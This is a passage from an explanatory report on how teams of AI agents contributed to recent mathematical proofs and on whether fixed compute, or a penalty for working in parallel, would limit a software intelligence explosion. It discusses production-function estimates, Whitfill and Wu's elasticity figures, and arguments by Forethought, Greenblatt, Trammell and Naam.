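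One advance in this work came from a single subagent that ran for about three and a half hours. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* records that the main agent had told it to develop a particular idea. The subagent found that the idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. Running many subagents gave more chances for such a success, but the successful run was itself sequential.

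Anthropic did not expect the August techniques to lead to a full proof. The proof released in November came from Claude's work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company. Alpöge writes that he guided Claude to a setting resembling a simpler one in which two ideas had already worked together. Claude then contributed steps in parts of mathematics that Alpöge had not mastered. One step was to repeat a transformation √X times when studying prime numbers up to X.

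Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a timeline that runs from 6 October to 16 November and starts from a result that OpenAI had announced. It dates the main ideas and does not count agents, so it gives little indication of how much work ran in parallel. But the later ideas built on earlier ones, and a mathematician chose the direction for at least some of them.

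Checking the proof took far less time than finding it. The Lean code has 17 million lines in 175,187 modules. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that every module compiled without errors on the day the code was released. One independent checker went through the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and two tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis.

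### More agents or better models

None of these records shows how much the number of agents contributed, because models improved at the same time. Carlini had also given the compiler project to earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but it could not compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 succeeded with 16 agents, but Carlini reports no run with a single agent, so the project does not measure the speedup from using more of them.

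The Navier–Stokes group was about a hundred times as large as the group that solved the easier problem. But its problem was harder, it started with the other group's solution, and OpenAI moved the group's agents to a further trained version of the model during the work. OpenAI describes this model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. A smaller group using the same model might have taken longer to find the proof, or might not have found it.

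Suppose a company switches to a better model, uses ten times as many agents and gets ten times as many results. The new model might be no better at this task, with results proportional to the number of agents, or it might be ten times as productive, with the extra agents adding nothing. The totals are consistent with either explanation or any combination of the two.

Failed searches are also less likely to become public. OpenAI first set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. The agents used about 300 billion output tokens, some 170 billion of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes. Besides the Navier–Stokes solution, OpenAI's announcement reported only the solution for fluids without viscosity. Staff moved agents away from the remaining problems before those had received a full attempt, so even this record does not give a success rate.

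To separate the two effects, researchers would have to run the same model on the same problem with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, then repeat the runs with an older model. They would need several runs of each kind, because a single success may be luck, and would have to give every group the same hints and starting material. The controlled studies of teams do some of this, but with far fewer agents and much smaller problems.

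## Estimates and expert judgement on speeding up AI research

AI researchers think of changes to their models and run experiments to find out which ones work. As AI agents take over more of the thinking, they could do the work of thousands of times as many researchers as a company has now, but the experiments would still need processors. Economists and forecasters disagree about how much research would speed up if labour became abundant but the compute for experiments stayed fixed.

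The answer matters because better algorithms let a company run more automated AI researchers on the same processors, and those researchers may find still better algorithms. Forecasters call this feedback loop a software intelligence explosion if it keeps accelerating progress without new hardware.

### A ceiling from fixed compute

Tom Davidson analyses the problem in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a formula that economists call a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

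Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress in AI algorithms, K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour. Each is measured as a multiple of its level today, so all three equal one now. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ).

Suppose K stays at one while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the compute term remains, so the pace can never exceed

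α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights and ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. If ρ is zero, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), and with equal weights the pace grows as the square root of labour, with no ceiling. If ρ is positive, the two inputs are substitutes, and the pace eventually grows in proportion to labour.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
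|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | none |

The row for −1 follows Amdahl's law, because the formula reduces to 1/(α + (1 − α)/L), where α, the weight of compute, replaces the serial fraction.

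Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings on the speedup of between about 2 and 100 times. The research group Epoch AI cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. It argued that such a value would stop a software-only explosion before algorithms became even ten times as efficient.

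The ceiling also depends heavily on α. Forethought sets α at 0.5 and treats it as less important than ρ. But with ρ at −0.2, lowering α to 0.4 raises the ceiling from 32 to 98, and raising it to 0.6 lowers the ceiling to 13.

Even a low limit on the speedup would allow a large change. At 32 times today's pace, researchers would make a year's progress in about eleven days. But they could not sustain this pace indefinitely with fixed compute if each new improvement took more experiments to find than the last.

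### What four companies bought

Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from AI companies' own choices. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. For a company that minimises its costs, the production function implies

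ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where H is the number of employees, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) was 2.58, meaning that when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose about sixfold. With an elasticity that high, labour and compute are substitutes, and fixed compute does not cap the speedup in research.

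Whitfill and Wu then tried a version that counts experiments instead of total compute. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need to test it at close to the size of their company's largest models. The number of these near-frontier experiments a company can run is proportional to its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training, so the number stays the same if both grow tenfold.

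This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments would not speed up progress.

The two versions disagree because the price of compute fell while training runs grew. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as it became cheaper, which looks like substituting compute for labour. But the largest runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, so the same shift in spending can look like companies paying more for something they could not replace with labour.

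Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The second version therefore assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which partly explains why it accounts for 98% of the variation.

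The first version uses better data, but including the size of training runs in the equation completely changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if total compute were the right measure. Both versions also rely on headcounts that include staff outside research, and on wages that Whitfill and Wu partly inferred from job postings and salary websites.

The elasticity matters so much because of how it enters their model of the feedback loop. The quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

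θ × A^φ × F^λ

where F combines compute and labour, θ is a constant, and φ is below one if proportional improvements get harder to find. The exponent λ, which is at most one, reduces the return when more research happens at once. After automation, the labour in F grows with A because better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers.

Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.6. If σ is above one, an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed one, and the sum of 1.1 meets that condition. If σ is exactly one, only labour's share of λ counts. With equal weights that share is 0.3, which brings the sum to 0.8, so no explosion occurs. If σ is below one, φ alone must exceed one, and here it doesn't. If φ did exceed one, even a fixed number of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

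### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

Forethought objects to applying estimates from other industries to AI research. Economists typically measure ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two. In the formula, doubling labour raises output by 38% if ρ is −0.4, by 40% if it is −0.2 and by 41% if it is zero. These cases are nearly impossible to tell apart in messy data, but the formula limits the total gain from adding labour to 5.7-fold in the first case and 32-fold in the second, and sets no limit in the third.

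Estimates over longer periods also tend to give values of ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that people eventually invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Forethought argues that AI researchers who think quickly could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades. This would require them to find and test new ways of working without many more experiments.

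Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has offered an extreme example of replacing compute with labour. With enough AI researchers, a company could have them work through a neural network's calculations in their heads, so no experiment would need its own processors. The example shows that there is no strict ceiling in principle. But AI researchers also run on processors, and doing the calculations this way would take far more compute than running the experiment directly.

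Most economic estimates count workers without measuring whether they become smarter or faster. Forethought expects ability to matter a great deal in research and cites a survey of eight AI researchers by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. The researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times faster.

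If that guess is right, better researchers alone would exceed the ceiling of 5.7 implied by the manufacturing estimate. But eight guesses are very weak evidence. Even if the eight were a random sample of AI researchers, a 93% confidence interval for the true median would run from their second-lowest answer to their second-highest. The respondents also had no direct experience of the scenario, because nobody has observed a company staffed entirely by its best employee.

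Forethought also questions the low ceilings, because abundant labour could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and make every part of the software more efficient. After discussing such possibilities with AI researchers, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, though he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

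Within that range, he expects compute to make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests that compute would matter sooner, because with 1,000 times the labour, research goes 32 times as fast if ρ is zero but only 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2.

Companies might also improve AI in ways that need few large experiments, such as writing better software around existing models. In the production function, the worst bottleneck limits research as a whole, but Forethought points out that only one of several routes to better AI has to work.

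Forethought very tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion despite limited compute. It defines an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (the amount of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in less than a year without more hardware.

### Whether experiments must be large

If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same processors. Forethought considers this a serious problem for the argument from fixed compute, because the number of experiments can grow even when compute does not. Sceptics reply that better algorithms also make the company's largest model more capable, so the number of experiments near that model's level does not increase.

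Greenblatt doubts that today's mix of compute and labour is a special point beyond which extra labour would stop helping. He notes that the compute available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet appeared, and 2025. If research went well only with a narrow range of compute per researcher, he argues, progress should have stalled during that growth.

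One reply is that near-frontier experiments did not become ten million times as common, because the largest models grew too. If researchers had been limited to models no larger than AlexNet, more compute might have stopped helping them long ago. Likewise, they might have learned nothing about tool use or long chains of reasoning however many experiments they ran on models as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

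Forethought replies that if this argument were right, progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. Forethought sees no sign that progress slowed as a result. This is good evidence against a strict bottleneck but weaker evidence against a partial one, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and may have made up for some of the loss.

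Researchers learn from smaller experiments, but not reliably. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas said that changes that help at small scale can hurt at larger scales, and that developers have to keep doing large runs to find out. Still, some discoveries carry over very well. Models many thousands of times larger than the original transformers still use the transformer design.

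A company that can't run enough large experiments could also aim for a smaller model. It might develop algorithms for a model trained with a thousandth of the compute available to it, and run a thousand times as many experiments close to that size. By one rough estimate, it would give up about four years' worth of progress in algorithms by training the smaller model. The trade would be worthwhile if abundant AI researchers could then make more than four years' progress in a short time.

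### Slow companies and fast ones

Greenblatt also helped develop a thought experiment about three companies that have the same total compute, equal to one H100 processor running for ten million years, but different amounts of labour.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to leading AI companies now | Level of the world's 100 best |
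| Working time | One week | One year | 50 years |
| H100 processors | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The slow company has 625,000 processors per researcher but only a week to decide what to do with them, so most people expect it to achieve far less than the normal company. The automated company's labour advantage over the normal company is even larger than the normal company's advantage over the slow one. The argument is that anyone who thinks a lack of labour would hold the slow company back so much should also expect extra labour to help the automated company a great deal, unless the benefit of adding labour happens to drop sharply at about the level today's companies have.

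The production function implies such a turning point when ρ is negative. Ignoring differences in ability, the slow, normal and automated companies have about 15, 4,000 and ten million researcher-years. With equal weights at the normal company and ρ at −0.2, the slow company makes about a 34th as much progress as the normal company, and the automated company makes 12 times as much as the normal company. In this formula, a more negative ρ lowers both figures. At −0.4, the slow company makes about a 59th of the normal company's progress, and the automated company makes five times the normal company's progress.

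The thought experiment therefore can't establish a large speedup without Greenblatt's historical argument that today's mix of compute and labour is not special. A company that has chosen its spending well would gain about equally from another dollar of either, which is a reason to think the present mix is balanced. Greenblatt gives this reason little weight because AI companies cannot simply pay more to get much better researchers.

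Some of the slow company's difficulty comes from waiting rather than from a shortage of ideas, because an ordinary training run takes longer than a week and extra processors can shorten it only up to a point. The automated company's 50 years represent AI researchers who think about 50 times as fast as people but run their experiments on processors no faster than before, so those years should not count as time for a 50-year training run.

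The slow company would also use methods designed for a very different mix of labour and compute. If AI research had always had scarce labour and abundant compute, researchers would have automated more of their work and designed training runs to finish sooner. It is much harder to imagine how well a company would do after decades of such adjustment, and the same is true of the automated company.

### The parallelization penalty

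Even with unlimited compute, a thousand researchers working for a month may achieve less than one researcher working for a thousand months. The thousand may repeat each other's work, and they cannot build on results their colleagues have not yet found. In Whitfill and Wu's model, λ measures this shortfall, called the parallelization penalty.

Ord has estimated λ for teams of AI agents by comparing them with a single agent using more tokens. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that using ten times as many agents was worth about as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7. A team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four used half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in half the time.

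If the same λ held for larger teams, a thousand agents would achieve as much as one agent with 27 to 125 times the tokens. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. When labour and compute are substitutes, Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion requires φ to exceed 0.5 if λ is 0.5, or 0.3 if λ is 0.7.

The penalty also lowers the ceiling from fixed compute if λ applies to both inputs together, as in Whitfill and Wu's model. A ceiling of 32 then becomes 32^λ, or between about 6 and 11. These figures are rough because Ord measured how well teams complete tasks, and the penalty for a whole research programme could be larger or smaller.

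Ord notes that his comparison may be unfair to teams at larger scales. The measurements stop before a single agent runs out of context, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once (a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example). An agent that works past that limit must replace its earlier reasoning with a summary, and Ord guesses that its returns then fall somewhat. But agents in a team also have to share summaries of their work, so he is unsure how much the team would gain by comparison.

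A constant λ also implies that enough researchers could make research go arbitrarily fast. At a λ of 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers would make research go a million times as fast. The economist Philip Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

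Trammell therefore proposes a limit that changes over time. At any moment, existing tools and methods can divide, coordinate and recombine the work of a limited number of researchers, and any others add nothing. He calls these tools and methods parallelization technology. Examples include simulators that let engineers test many changes at once and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If a laboratory's methods could make use of 10,000 AI researchers, a million would do no better until the methods improved.

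The effect of automation then depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth in research effort, the usual models still apply and may predict an explosion. If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

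This limit is separate from the ceiling on experiments. More compute would allow more experiments at once but would not shorten the critical path of each one. A million AI researchers would also need a million useful tasks. Copies of one model tend to have the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did together.

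AI systems that do research have advantages over people as well. New copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and records of experiments without years of training, so automation could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. Trammell also expects developers to learn to make AI teams more varied than human ones. He argues that past growth rates can't settle whether his limit will prevent or even delay an explosion, because human research rarely tested how many people could usefully work at once. He doesn't claim that it will do either.

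Nobody has measured how large a group of agents can get before extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups the same research problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, for a fixed time. Researchers could then find out how far better coordination tools raise the limit. Fixing the time would help separate the penalty for working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

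### The dispute over swarms

Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that large groups of agents add speed more than ability. More agents can solve many problems sooner, but on harder problems the gains from adding agents often shrink very quickly and may stop. He extends both the measured gains and the assumptions behind several forecasts of an intelligence explosion to a billion agents, and finds that the forecasts assume gains many times larger than the measurements suggest.

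Naam had tentatively estimated that the feedback loop from better algorithms was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He doubts that adding more agents can close this gap on its own, because self-sustaining progress may require new concepts. He finds it hard to see how even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems without large improvements in how agents share work.

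Naam's distinction between speed and ability is less clear for research than for a single test question. A company that finishes every project in half the time doubles its pace of progress, even if each project was already within its reach. Agents that find better algorithms sooner can also use them sooner in the next round of research. His conclusion therefore depends on whether progress comes mainly from many projects that agents can already complete or from a few breakthroughs that they can't make.

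The strongest objection to his forecast is that the returns on teams of agents are changing. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) noted that many such teams relied on elaborate prompts and said this was unlikely to last. Measurements of those teams may be a poor guide to models that have learned to cooperate in training. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) admits he expected that people would have to design teams of agents as carefully as they design companies, but he now thinks AI can learn to organise work for itself.

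Anthropic saw some signs of this in its search for software flaws, where agents in the team built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. The company predicts that such coordination will eventually do better than large numbers of agents working separately. But these agents did not depend on each other's results, and Anthropic found coordination much harder on tasks where agents did. AI research involves both kinds of work, since researchers can test many ideas separately but must combine the successful ones in a single model.

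Naam accepts that returns may change and that he has less experimental data than he would like. His extrapolation to a billion agents also goes far beyond any team researchers have tested. The same objection applies to extending Ord's λ to a million agents, where a small change in the exponent makes a large difference. A million agents are worth 1,000 times one agent's tokens if λ is 0.5, and about 16,000 times if it is 0.7.

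Better models may also matter more than larger teams. In his introduction to Naam's essay, the economist Noah Smith wondered how much the limits of teams matter while models keep improving so steadily. His *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises the evidence on both sides. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's progress. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated but that each further unit of progress took more resources than the last.

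Both findings can be true, because progress can speed up while becoming more expensive, as long as spending or researchers' productivity rises faster than the difficulty. Neither finding shows what would happen with fixed compute, because AI companies were adding processors throughout. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but training compute was still growing. Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate because it relies on data Anthropic has not published.

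Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, where AI went from making mistakes in simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. He argues that in both fields AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and that progress often comes from persistence and combining ideas from neighbouring areas. The comparison is strongest for software improvements that a quick test can measure, and weaker for ideas that work only in very large models. A computer can check a long proof in minutes, but a company may have to use a large share of its processors for weeks to find out whether one such idea works.

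According to Clark, researchers at Google DeepMind likewise expect physical resources and testing to limit AI scientists more than a lack of promising ideas will. They were writing about science in general, where a test may require a laboratory. In AI research the equivalent resource is compute, which a company can divide between running more AI researchers and running more of their experiments. If experiments are the scarcer input, adding AI researchers on the same processors would slow progress.
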